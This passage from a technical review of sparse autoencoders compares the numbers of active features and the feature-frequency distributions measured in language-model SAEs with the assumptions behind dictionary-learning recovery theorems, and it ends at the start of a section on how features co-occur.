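If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their decoder directions overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents,

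c_dec = (2 / (h(h − 1))) Σ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

where h is the number of latents, wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and the sum runs over pairs with i < j. In the larger toy model, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 11, the correct value. This held for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It remained roughly true when they squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that the true directions had to overlap.

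They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models. For layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec had a clear minimum at an L0 of about 200. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200 but was almost flat over a wide range above that. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum was around 200 with BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 with JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for that layer is 200 to 250. Most of the open-source SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, including SAEs for much larger models.

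Sparse probing gives some independent support. It tests how well a simple classifier can detect a known property of the text from a few latents, here 16. On a benchmark of more than 100 such tasks, the SAEs performed best near the point where c_dec begins to rise steeply. This result does not prove that the latents are the true features, but it makes it less likely that the figure of 200 is only an artifact of the cosine measure.

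The figure of 200 is not a direct measurement of k, mainly because c_dec already presumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. The proof that mixing features raises c_dec assumes they are exactly perpendicular. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, which only adds a constant background. But if related features have related directions, the true dictionary has a higher c_dec than a perpendicular one, and the L0 that minimises c_dec need not equal the true k. It would also be circular to choose L0 by minimising the overlap between latents and then cite the small overlap as evidence that the true features are incoherent.

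The result also depends on the size of the SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, c_dec was lowest with about 7.6 latents active, which is the average number of features active among the 25 most frequent. If a language model has many more than 32,768 features at one layer, k could be well above 200.

A single L0 may not suit all latents. In Gemma 2 2B, some latents appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one too low.

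### Description length and variation between tokens

Another way to choose L0 is to ask which SAE gives the shortest description of the activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, estimated the number of bits needed for one activation as

L0 × (B + log₂ h)

where B is the number of bits for each coefficient and log₂ h is the number needed to specify which of the h latents is active. An open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 coordinates of the activation directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although that loses nothing, while the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

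The opposite extreme is a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. L0 is then 1, but just specifying which latent is active takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the formula instead of adding them.) The shortest description lies between the two extremes.

The same paper gives a small example of how minimising L0 can select the wrong dictionary. Suppose features A and B are each active in 10% of samples. Instead of one latent for each feature, an SAE could have one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. This always lowers L0, because one latent is active instead of two when A and B occur together. If the features are independent, the three-latent version has a slightly longer description, at 0.954 bits per sample instead of 0.938, so minimising description length selects the two true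 features. But if A and B occur together in 8% of samples, the three-latent version needs only 0.685 bits. Minimising description length therefore also selects the wrong dictionary when features are strongly correlated.

Ayonrinde and colleagues found an optimum only for images of handwritten digits, so the method has not yet produced an estimate of k for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it can't select L0 for an SAE of a given size.

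All these methods give one number per layer, but k presumably varies from token to token. Some theorems, including the 2015 analysis of gradient updates, require every sample to have at most k active features, so a low average is not enough. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), SAEs could divide their latents freely among tokens, and the distribution of active latents per token had two peaks. The lower peak came from the special token that marks the beginning of a text, for which the SAE used about 10 latents. We rarely have a good idea of the right count, but for this token one latent should be enough, according to the paper, so the SAE's count is about ten times too high.

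*AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE that assigns more latents to more complex text. A linear probe estimates the text's complexity from the activation, and a fixed formula converts that estimate into a number of latents. Because the link between complexity and the number of latents is built into the design, it is not evidence that complex text has more true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention another adaptive design that keeps adding latents until their combined size matches that of the activation. If the atoms are perpendicular, the squared length of the activation equals the sum of the squared coefficients, so the sizes should match once all active features are included. In practice, this leads to a much higher L0 than researchers normally use. Like c_dec, the design relies on features being nearly perpendicular.

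### Comparison with √d

The table compares these numbers with √d and with √d/ln d, which is the limit in the 2015 analysis when μ and the unstated constant are both 1. The figures for GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B are settings that researchers chose, and nobody has shown that they match k.

| Model | d | √d | √d/ln d | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 28 | 4.2 | 65 (setting) |
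| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 45 | 5.9 | about 200 (estimate) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 48 | 6.2 | 200 to 300 (estimate) |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 64 | 7.7 | 80 to 320 (settings) |

The estimates are at least four times √d and more than thirty times √d/ln d. Even an L0 of 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low for Gemma 2 2B, is twice √d for that model. With a realistic μ, the estimates exceed √d/(μ ln d) by even more. The largest inner product among 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions is about 6/√d, so μ is about 6 and √d/(μ ln d) is about 1.

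Recovery may still be possible with these numbers, because the limits leave out constant factors. A constant of 5 in front of √d would allow 200 active features in Gemma 2 2B.

Where a proof does state its constants, they make the limit much stricter. *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (Chatterji and Bartlett, 2017) removes the logarithm from the limit, so that k can grow in proportion to √d. But it requires k to be at most √d/(2000M²), where M is an upper bound on the coefficients and exceeds 1, so even two active features would require d to be more than 16 million. The algorithm also needs a starting dictionary in which every entry is already close to its true value. (The original version claimed convergence from a random start, but Chatterji and Bartlett later withdrew that claim.) Since the constants settle so little, it is more useful to ask whether the √d limit is fundamental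 or comes from the methods of proof.

### Where the √d limit comes from

The limit comes partly from the coefficients, which can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is known. Suppose that any two atoms have an inner product of at most μ/√d, and that two different sets of k atoms produce the same activation. As in the first section, the difference between the two representations is a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. Let c be the largest coefficient in absolute value, and take the inner product of the sum with that coefficient's atom. That atom contributes c, and the others contribute at most (2k − 1) × c × μ/√d in total. They can cancel c only if (2k − 1)μ/√d is at least 1, so the coefficients are unique whenever 2k − 1 is less than √d/μ. For Gemma 2 2B with μ = 1, this guarantees uniqueness up to k = 24.

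For some incoherent dictionaries, ambiguity really does begin at √d. In four dimensions, take the four coordinate directions together with

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2
(1, −1, 1, −1)/2
(1, 1, −1, −1)/2
(1, −1, −1, 1)/2

No two of these eight atoms have an inner product above 1/2, so μ = 1. The activation (1, 0, 1, 0) is both the sum of the first and third coordinate directions and the sum of the first two vectors in the list. Each sum uses k = 2 = √4 atoms, and no method could tell which pair produced the activation. In 4,096 dimensions, the same construction gives an activation that can be written as a combination of 64 atoms in two different ways.

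This is why Arora et al. and Chatterji and Bartlett both describe √d as the information-theoretic limit for incoherent dictionaries. But this limit is a worst case, because the ambiguous activations require a carefully arranged dictionary and a carefully chosen support. Random supports would almost never produce them.

The other source is the clustering proof's comparison of pairs of samples, in which a shared feature's contribution of 1 has to stand out from the interference between the other features. With k = 200, d = 2,304, coefficients of ±1 and random atoms, the interference is typically about k/√d, or 4.2, which is too large for a single shared feature to be detected. Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014) point out in *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* that these methods also need two random samples to have only a few features in common. The expected number is k²/m,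 which is large when m is close to d and k is well above √d. For k = 200 and m = 32,768 it is only about 1.2, so in a very large dictionary the interference is the more serious problem.

### What is possible beyond √d

If the dictionary is known and satisfies restricted isometry, methods from compressed sensing can find the coefficients for much larger k. The condition is roughly

k ln(m/k) < d

up to a constant factor. The left side is approximately the logarithm of the number of possible supports, and the d coordinates of an activation have to carry enough information to pick out one of them. For Gemma 2 2B with k = 200 and m = 32,768, the left side is about 1,020, well below 2,304. Even with a million features it would be about 1,700. A constant factor of 2 would leave the first case just inside the limit and the second outside. By this standard 200 active features could be few enough,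 but the calculation assumes that somebody has already found the dictionary.

When the dictionary is unknown, several algorithms have guarantees for k far above √d, but each has a drawback. The algorithm by Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues handles k up to d divided by a power of log d. It assumes that each atom noticeably affects a limited set of coordinates, and that these sets overlap little. When a feature is active, the coordinates in its set tend to be high together. The algorithm tries every small group of coordinates, keeps the groups whose sums are unusually high more often than expected, and uses them to estimate whole atoms.

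The search takes on the order of d to the power log² d steps. With d = 2,304 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, that is about 10²⁰⁰. The assumption about coordinates is also hard to justify for language models, where single coordinates rarely mean much. Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues defend it by arguing that a feature in real data, such as images, should not involve most of the coordinates.

*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) gives an algorithm that needs neither special coordinates nor incoherence. It uses the average of a high power of ⟨u, y⟩ over the samples y, where u is a unit vector. If u is an atom, this inner product is small in most samples and large in the few where the atom's feature is active. The high power magnifies the large values, so the average peaks near the atoms. Finding the peaks of such a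 polynomial is hard in general, so the algorithm uses the sum-of-squares method to approximate the task by a convex problem whose size grows with the accuracy required.

The guarantee holds when a small enough constant fraction of features is active at once. It replaces incoherence with three conditions on the coefficients. Two features must rarely have large coefficients in the same sample, their signs must behave as if they were random, and the average of a high power of the coefficient must be similar for every feature. Barak and colleagues show why a condition like the first is necessary. If two features were always active together and had independent, normally distributed coefficients, the rotation problem from the previous section would apply to their two atoms.

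The running time is polynomial if k/m shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/d. If k/m stays constant, the running time grows as d to the power log d. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* (2016) reduced the second case to polynomial time, as long as m/d and the permitted error stay constant. The error is the main weakness of both results. Arora and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that most applications need an error of about 1/k in each atom, and that the original sum-of-squares algorithm would take exponential time to reach it.

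*Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that reaches arbitrarily small error with k nearly proportional to d and m larger than d. Earlier work had achieved this for square dictionaries but required more than d⁸ samples. Novikov and White assume restricted isometry, evenly spread atoms, supports chosen uniformly at random, and coefficients that are symmetric about zero and bounded above and below.

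Their algorithm also compares samples, but it doesn't need to decide whether any particular pair shares a feature. It picks one sample and weights every other sample by the square of its inner product with the first. Samples that share features with the first get slightly more weight on average. Over a large dataset, these small differences add up, and the weighted data varies more along the atoms active in the first sample. After correcting for the overall shape of the data, the algorithm takes the k directions with the most excess variation. These span nearly the same subspace as the k active atoms.

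When two or more such subspaces have exactly one feature in common, they intersect in a line, which gives an estimate of that feature's atom. With k = 200 and m = 32,768, intersecting three subspaces at a time would be enough to isolate each atom somewhere in the data. The algorithm then uses the estimated atoms to find which features are active in each sample, and with which signs, and averages the samples to refine the estimates.

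The algorithm needs about d⁴ samples when k is nearly proportional to d, or 3 × 10¹³ for Gemma 2 2B. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 × 10⁹ activations. Novikov and White think a better proof could reduce the number of samples to d³, or about 10¹⁰. But the algorithm also compares every sample with every other, so its running time grows as the square of the number of samples.

The "nearly proportional" limit on k also involves a large factor, since it is d divided by slightly more than the sixth power of log d. For d = 2,304, with natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the limit is about 0.01, which is less than one active feature. It exceeds √d only when d is above about 10²⁰. The theorem shows that √d is not a fundamental barrier for dictionaries with restricted isometry, but it gives no guarantee at the size of a real model.

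Experiments are more informative about that range. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, described in the first section, k was twice √d and k ln(m/k) was about equal to d. By the second standard, this was a harder problem than Gemma 2 2B with 200 active features among 32,768, yet the plain TopK SAE found nearly all the atoms. So an SAE can recover the dictionary even when k is above √d, although the data in that test were unusually favourable and the other three SAE designs failed.

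## Are features used about equally often?

Features are almost certainly not used about equally often. The classical theorems allow feature frequencies to differ only by constant factors, but in published SAEs the most common latents are active hundreds or thousands of times as often as the rare ones. Newer theorems drop this requirement, but they either need enormous amounts of data or cover only the most common features.

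### Measured frequencies

The frequency of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. The average frequency is L0/h, where h is the number of latents, so an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100 has an average frequency of 0.3%. To see how frequencies spread around the average, researchers sort the latents from most to least frequent and fit a power law, in which the latent at rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−α). If α is 0, all latents are equally frequent. An α of 1 gives Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly follow.

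In the TopK SAEs that Gao and colleagues released for GPT-2 small, latent frequencies come close to Zipf's law. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* fits them with a curve proportional to 1/(i + 6.8), where i is the latent's frequency rank, with R² = 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. On this curve, the most common latent is active about 2,600 times as often as the one at rank 20,000. Beyond that rank, the measured frequencies fall below the curve.

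*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) reports exponents from 1.00 to 1.20 for TopK SAEs trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. These fits also hold only in the middle of the range, with a sharp drop among the rarest latents. The exact shape of the drop is uncertain because the counts come from just 100,000 tokens, and a latent active once in a million tokens would usually not appear in a sample that small.

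Two of the Gemma Scope SAEs have flatter curves. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) measured exponents between ranks 100 and 10,000 of 0.74 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.57 for the one with 32,000.

With an exponent near 1, the common features depart furthest from the theorems' condition. If 32,768 latents followed the GPT-2 curve exactly, the most common would be 500 times as frequent as the average, while the rarest would be about an eighth as frequent. Very common features are a problem for the proof of the clustering method, which tests whether three samples share a feature by counting how many other samples are linked to all three. Suppose samples 1 and 2 contain feature F, sample 3 contains feature G, and no feature is in all three. Any new sample with both F and G is still linked to all three.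 If F and G are each active in 10% of samples, they occur together in about 1%, which is more often than an average feature occurs.

With steeper curves, the rare features fall further below the average frequency. At an exponent of 2, the rarest of 32,768 features would be about 54,000 times less frequent than the average.

### Which parts of the curve come from the SAE?

The theorems concern the frequencies of true features, and those of latents can differ from them at every point of the curve.

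Training may cause the drop among the rarest latents. According to *Adaptive Sparse Allocation*, a latent that is seldom active receives few gradient updates, so it becomes less useful and is active even less often, and may eventually die. The paper calls a latent "dying" if it is among the rarest quarter and less than 60% as frequent as the fitted curve predicts, and it adds a term to the loss that trains these latents on whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. But the activations could also contain fewer rare features than a power law predicts, and we can't tell from the frequencies alone which explanation is right.

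The slope in the middle is also unreliable, because an SAE could make common features look rarer than they are. Michaud and colleagues list several ways this could happen. Feature absorption makes a general latent active less often than its feature. A latent for a combination of features is active less often than either feature. An SAE can also spread many latents over one common multidimensional feature, and if it uses ten, each may be active only a tenth as often as the feature.

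The most common latents are better supported, since Sun, Stolfo and colleagues traced dense latents to the activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on the outputs of two text-embedding models. The larger SAEs had about as many common latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. When the same data was clustered with k-means, however, all the clusters shrank as their number grew. The common latents therefore seem to reflect something stable in the data, while the length of the tail depends on the size of the SAE. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, though, because the average frequency must equal L0/h.

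Even without evidence from SAEs, we would also expect unequal frequencies, because the frequencies of concepts in natural data tend to follow power laws. For this reason, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic data for testing SAEs, uses Zipf's law by default.

Michaud and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the exponent without an SAE, though they call it highly speculative. Suppose a language model learns features in order of frequency, and each missing feature adds to its loss in proportion to how often it occurs. After the model has learned N features, the remaining loss is the total frequency of all the others, which is proportional to N^(−(α − 1)). Published measurements of how the loss of language models falls with their size give exponents of 0.07 and 0.34, so α would be between 1.07 and 1.34. (The paper also treats the slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 as values of α − 1, but by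 its own definition they are values of α.)

### How common must a concept be to get a latent?

A simple model by Michaud and colleagues predicts that SAEs acquire features in order of frequency, starting with the most common. Suppose the features are perpendicular and each is either absent or present with a coefficient of 1. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, but only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. Giving a latent to a feature with frequency pᵢ therefore reduces the average loss per token by pᵢ(1 − λ), so h latents reduce the loss most when they cover the h most common features. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which SAEs learned latents for concepts roughly in order of frequency.

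Under this model, if frequencies follow Zipf's law and L0 is 100, the rarest feature to get its own latent in an SAE with 131,072 latents is active about once in 16,000 tokens. With 16 million latents, it is active about once in 3 million tokens. An SAE would need nearly 500 million latents to include a feature active once in 100 million tokens.

### Why rare features are hard to learn

A feature that is active once in 100 million tokens appears about 100 times in 10 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which such a feature would appear about 400 times.

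A hundred appearances may be too few to learn a rare feature's atom, even if we know which activations contain the feature. Suppose 200 nearly perpendicular features are active at once, with coefficients of +1 or −1, and we choose only activations in which the rare feature has a coefficient of +1. The average of n such activations is the rare atom plus a remainder from the other features, and the squared length of this remainder is about 200/n. For n = 100 this is 2, so the average's cosine similarity with the atom is only 1/√3, or 0.58. Reaching 0.9 takes about 850 appearances. An SAE that has already learned the common features can do better by subtracting them, but it also has to detect which activations contain the rare one.

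A larger SAE can make the shortage worse. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the loss to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. With 128 times as many latents, training would take about 23 times as many tokens, so each latent would be active on fewer than a fifth as many tokens as before, on average. The researchers point out that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would approach zero. Rare latents also hardly affect the loss, so its convergence is little evidence that they have been learned well.

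That small effect on the loss is a problem even with unlimited data. *SynthSAEBench* notes that very frequent features dominate the reconstruction loss. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, and a second latent for it reduces its squared error by 0.1% of the feature's squared size. The average loss then falls by 0.00001 of that squared size. A latent for a new feature of the same size, active once in 100,000 tokens, would reduce the loss by at most the same amount. Peter and Søgaard measured the mean squared value of each latent, which combines how often it is active with how strongly. This value fell with rank, with power-law exponents from 1.03 to 1.27, and fell faster among the smallest values.

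Michaud and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this competition. One very common feature had several dimensions, and every additional latent improved its reconstruction slightly. The other features were simple, and the i-th had a frequency proportional to i^(−1.5). The best allocation of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the common feature. It is unclear whether this happens in real SAEs. When the toy features varied in strength, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, SAEs gained almost nothing from using more than about two latents per dimension.

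### Alternating minimisation with unequal frequencies

Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, proved what they believe was the first recovery guarantee for features with very different frequencies. It covers two standard algorithms. For each sample, both choose the k atoms with the largest inner products and find their coefficients by least squares. The method of optimal directions then refits the whole dictionary by least squares, while online dictionary learning takes one gradient step for each atom. The theorem has the following conditions:

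- Every sample has exactly k active features. To generate a support, switch on each feature independently, with its own probability of at most 1/6, and try again until exactly k are on.
- The coefficients have independent random signs, and their sizes are independent draws from a range between two positive constants. There is no noise.
- The mutual coherence is at most of order 1/log m. In addition, multiplying each atom by √pᵢ gives a matrix with a norm of at most order 1/√(log m).
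- The starting dictionary is within a distance of order 1/log m of the true one, both atom by atom and in a norm that gives common atoms more weight. A more distant start also works if it is incoherent and each estimated atom overlaps its own true atom more than any other by a factor of about log m.

If these conditions hold, each round with new samples reduces the error by at least a quarter, until it reaches a chosen target.

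The condition on the norm of the rescaled atoms limits how common a feature can be. The square of that norm is at least as large as every pᵢ, so no feature can be active in more than about 1/log m of the samples. For m = 131,072 and a constant of 1, the limit is 8.5%. True features as common as dense latents, which are active in more than 10% of samples, would exceed it.

The condition is otherwise easy to meet. When frequencies are equal and the atoms are evenly spread, it only requires k to be below about d/log m. For Gemma 2 2B with m = 32,768 and a constant of 1, that limit is about 220, so 200 active features would be allowed. The coherence condition is harder to meet, because with the same numbers it allows a largest inner product of 0.096, while random directions would reach about 0.125. The real constants are much less favourable. Ruetz and Schnass show only that one of them is at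 most 42, and at that value a dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions would need d to be in the tens of millions.

Rare features determine how much data the theorem needs. The number of samples per round grows as

log m / (p_min³ δ²)

where p_min is the frequency of the rarest feature and δ is the target error. For a feature active once in 10⁸ tokens, 1/p_min³ is 10²⁴. Ruetz and Schnass expect that a better proof could replace the cube with a power of 3/2, which would reduce this factor to 10¹². That is still 25 times the number of tokens used for the GPT-4 SAE, before counting the other factors.

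The guarantee also requires a suitable starting estimate for every atom, which Ruetz and Schnass consider unlikely with random initialization. They expect most atoms to converge even if some have poor starting estimates, but leave the proof for future work.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues avoid the problem of the rarest features by guaranteeing only the common ones. They consider a learned dictionary with h atoms, where h is smaller than the true number m. Their theorem, which they call the recovery principle, guarantees that the learned dictionary contains a close match for atom i if

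pᵢ ≥ C · T(h)

where T(h) is the sum of the frequencies of all features except the h most common. In other words, T(h) is the average number of features in an activation that are outside the top h. The constant C does not depend on h or m. The theorem also guarantees that one learned latent is active on almost the same inputs as feature i.

The theorem requires activations to be exact sums of k features with coefficients between 0 and 1. Given the support, the joint density of these coefficients must have positive upper and lower bounds, so they may depend on one another, but none can be fully determined by the others. When one feature is active, any other given feature must be absent at least a fixed fraction of the time. Both dictionaries must satisfy a one-sided form of restricted isometry, which requires only that combinations of up to 2k atoms not be too short. The learned dictionary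 must also use at most k atoms per activation and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Unlike most classical theorems, this one requires neither incoherence nor centred coefficients.

The proof starts with a dictionary that keeps only the h most common true atoms. Its loss is at most k · T(h), so the learned dictionary's loss is at most a constant times k · T(h). If the learned dictionary did not contain atom i, it would reconstruct many of the activations with feature i badly, and its loss would be at least some constant times pᵢ. When pᵢ is large enough compared with T(h), that loss would exceed the upper bound, so the learned dictionary must contain atom i.

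Peng and colleagues use subspaces to show that a low loss requires the atom, much as Hillar and Sommer did for identifiability. Here the subspaces match only approximately, and only for supports that the learned dictionary reconstructs well. Because every other feature is sometimes absent when feature i is active, enough of these supports remain to identify the line along aᵢ, and a learned atom must lie close to that line. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions themselves, used AI to prove the general theorems, and published versions checked in the proof language Lean.

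**How many atoms this covers.** Suppose the feature at rank i has frequency c · i^(−α), with α greater than 1. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

T(h) ≈ c · h^(1−α) / (α − 1)

when m is much larger than h. The condition then becomes

i^(−α) ≥ C · h^(1−α) / (α − 1)

Raising both sides to the power −1/α shows that the theorem covers ranks up to a constant times h^(1−1/α). Ignoring the constant, this is about 360 of the atoms in a dictionary of 131,072 at α = 2, about 50 at α = 1.5, and about 7 at α = 1.2, the steepest measured slope.

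At α = 1, the sum becomes T(h) ≈ c · ln(m/h), and the condition is i ≤ 1/(C ln(m/h)). The right-hand side doesn't grow if h and m increase in proportion. If m is ten times h, the right-hand side is 0.43/C, so with C at least 1 the theorem doesn't cover even the most common feature (i = 1). For k = 200 and h = 131,072, about 30 of the features in a typical activation would then be outside the top h, while no single feature's frequency can exceed 1.

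Below α = 1, the tail is even heavier. At α = 0.74, with a million true features, T(h) is about 57 times the frequency that the formula gives for the most common feature. The theorem can still apply if the power law stops early enough. If h is at least m, T(h) is zero and the theorem covers every atom. The drop among rare latents might be a sign that the power law does stop. But T(h) depends on features that are too rare to have their own latents in an SAE of size h, so we can't tell how large T(h) is from the frequencies of that SAE's latents.

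The constant C also matters, because the proof makes it larger than 32k · (8k)^(k−1), which is more than 10¹⁵ for k = 8 and more than 10⁶⁰⁰ for k = 200. Taken literally, the theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a realistic SAE. It does explain why common features should be recovered before rare ones, and Peng and colleagues test that idea on embedding models. They also note that the theorem covers every dictionary with a low enough loss, so it doesn't use any further structure in the best ones.

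Peng and colleagues report that, in simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the dictionary than the theorem guarantees. They generated 512-dimensional activations from 4,096 random directions, or atoms. Each activation had eight active features with coefficients between 0 and 1, and feature i was chosen with weight proportional to i^(−α), for five values of α from 0.8 to 2.4. They trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on about a billion examples each, and counted an atom as recovered if its cosine similarity with a decoder direction was at least 0.9. They measured the share recovered by how far down the frequency ranking they could go with at least 90% of the atoms recovered.

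At α = 1.6, with the correct L0 of 8, between 93.6% and 96.1% of the latents in the smaller SAEs had counterparts in all the larger ones, judged by when the latents were active. For an SAE with 2,048 latents, the formula h^(1−1/α) gives only about 17 atoms, which is less than 1%. Agreement between SAEs doesn't prove that the latents are true features, but it would be surprising if only 1% of them were. The results were fairly robust to small errors in L0, but setting it much too low reduced the agreement.

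These simulations mostly test whether rare features have too little weight in the loss, rather than whether they have too few samples. At α = 1.6, even the rarest of the 4,096 features appeared roughly 15,000 times during training, whereas a feature that occurs once in 10⁸ tokens would appear about 400 times in the GPT-4 SAE's training data.

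## Do features switch on independently?

Features probably don't switch on independently. In GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, some SAE latents are active together more often than expected by chance, while others tend to exclude one another. Most recovery theorems allow only mild dependence. One theorem allows almost any pattern of co-activation as long as a few samples have random supports, but ordinary text is unlikely to provide such samples.

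### How much dependence the theorems allow

Suppose features i and j are active with frequencies pᵢ and pⱼ, and active together with frequency pᵢⱼ. Under independence, pᵢⱼ equals pᵢpⱼ. Most theorems relax this to

pᵢⱼ ≤ C · pᵢ · pⱼ

where C is a constant that doesn't grow with d or m. In other words, the co-occurrence ratio can be at most C. A version in Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also covers larger groups. Given any set of up to about log m active features, the probability that another feature is active too may be at most a constant times k/m.

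Rare features easily exceed this limit. If two features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and share 20% of their firings, they are active together on 0.02% of tokens. Independence predicts 0.0001%, so the co-occurrence ratio is 200. For two equally frequent features, the ratio is the shared fraction divided by the frequency. Features active once in 100,000 tokens therefore have a ratio of 1,000 if they share 1% of their firings.

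The second theorem of Arora, Ge and Moitra allows larger ratios but lowers the maximum k, and in Gemma 2 2B a ratio of 200 would reduce that maximum to below one. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues would allow this pair, because each feature is often active without the other, but its constants are too large for a realistic SAE.

### Measured co-occurrence

Researchers often measure co-occurrence with the phi coefficient, φ, which is the correlation between two on/off variables. For two equally frequent latents, φ is roughly the shared fraction minus their frequency, so it would be about 0.2 for the pair in the example.

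*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) computed φ over 35 million tokens for all 209 million pairs of latents in an SAE for layer 20 of GPT-2 large. The SAE had 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64. The average absolute value of φ was 0.00227. Sampling error alone would give about 0.0001 if tokens were independent, so the dependence is real, but it is small for a typical pair. For two latents of average frequency (0.31%), an absolute value of 0.00227 corresponds to a co-occurrence ratio of 1.7 if φ is positive, or 0.3 if it is negative.

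The theorems, however, limit how dependent the most dependent pair can be, which can hardly be estimated from the average. If every latent had two partners with a φ of 0.2, these pairs would add only 0.00002 to the average.

Some of the measured dependence may come from the SAE. When Levinson added a penalty that discourages decoder directions from being combinations of a few shared directions, the average fell by 7.5%. But four other SAEs without the penalty averaged 0.00215, only slightly above the penalised SAE's 0.0021, so the penalty's effect may be smaller than 7.5%.

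Dependence is stronger within clusters of latents. Clarke's *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (2024) found more co-occurrence than chance predicts, even in large SAEs. Some groups of latents jointly represent one thing, such as the day of the week or the position within a URL. Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* reports that these clusters become smaller and rarer in GPT-2 small as the SAE gets wider. Narrow SAEs may create the co-occurrence, or wide ones may hide it by giving common combinations their own latents. In a comment on *Broken Latents*, Clarke notes that many of the pairs look like a general feature and a more specific one that implies it.

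Topics are another source of dependence. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) recorded which latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens, using 50,000 documents. Their SAE, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, had 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. When they divided the latents into two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three clusters, the English cluster split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for long scientific papers.

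A clustering algorithm returns clusters for any data, but these clusters also matched the arrangement of the decoder directions far better than chance. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found finer structure when they linked latents that were active in the same sentences of a biology textbook. Material from the same chapter ended up close together in the resulting graph, partly because they had selected latents using, among other things, how strongly each was concentrated in particular chapters.

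Topics alone can produce large co-occurrence ratios. Suppose code makes up 5% of tokens, and two features occur only in code, where they are independent. Their ratio over all text is 1/0.05, or 20. Each has a ratio of zero with any feature that never occurs in code.

Two studies tried to separate direct dependence between latents from dependence that other latents explain. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* predicts each latent's activation from a few others with a sparse regression, and links two latents if each helps to predict the other. For an SAE with 131,000 latents at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, 57,047 links appeared in at least two of 30 random samples, compared with 1,981 expected from shuffled data. The 302 links that appeared in all 30 included groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" and negations. The 57,047 links give each latent fewer than one neighbour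 on average, but each sample contained only 200 activations per latent, too few to detect most weak dependence.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, used an Ising model from physics. It assigns each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where sᵢ is +1 if latent i is active and −1 otherwise. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining direct interaction between two latents. In an SAE with an L0 of 64 for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, strong interactions in either direction picked out groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias.

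Negative interactions arise when latents divide a concept between them, for instance when each covers a different range of years. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar pattern in text-embedding models, where specific latents related to the same general latent rarely activate together.

Mutually exclusive features don't violate the assumptions of the clustering theorem, which only limit how often features occur together. But the 2015 analysis of gradient updates also requires every pair to occur together about as often as they would if they were independent. Two features that never occur together, such as one for Tuesday and one for Wednesday, would violate that condition.

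### A limit on shared firings
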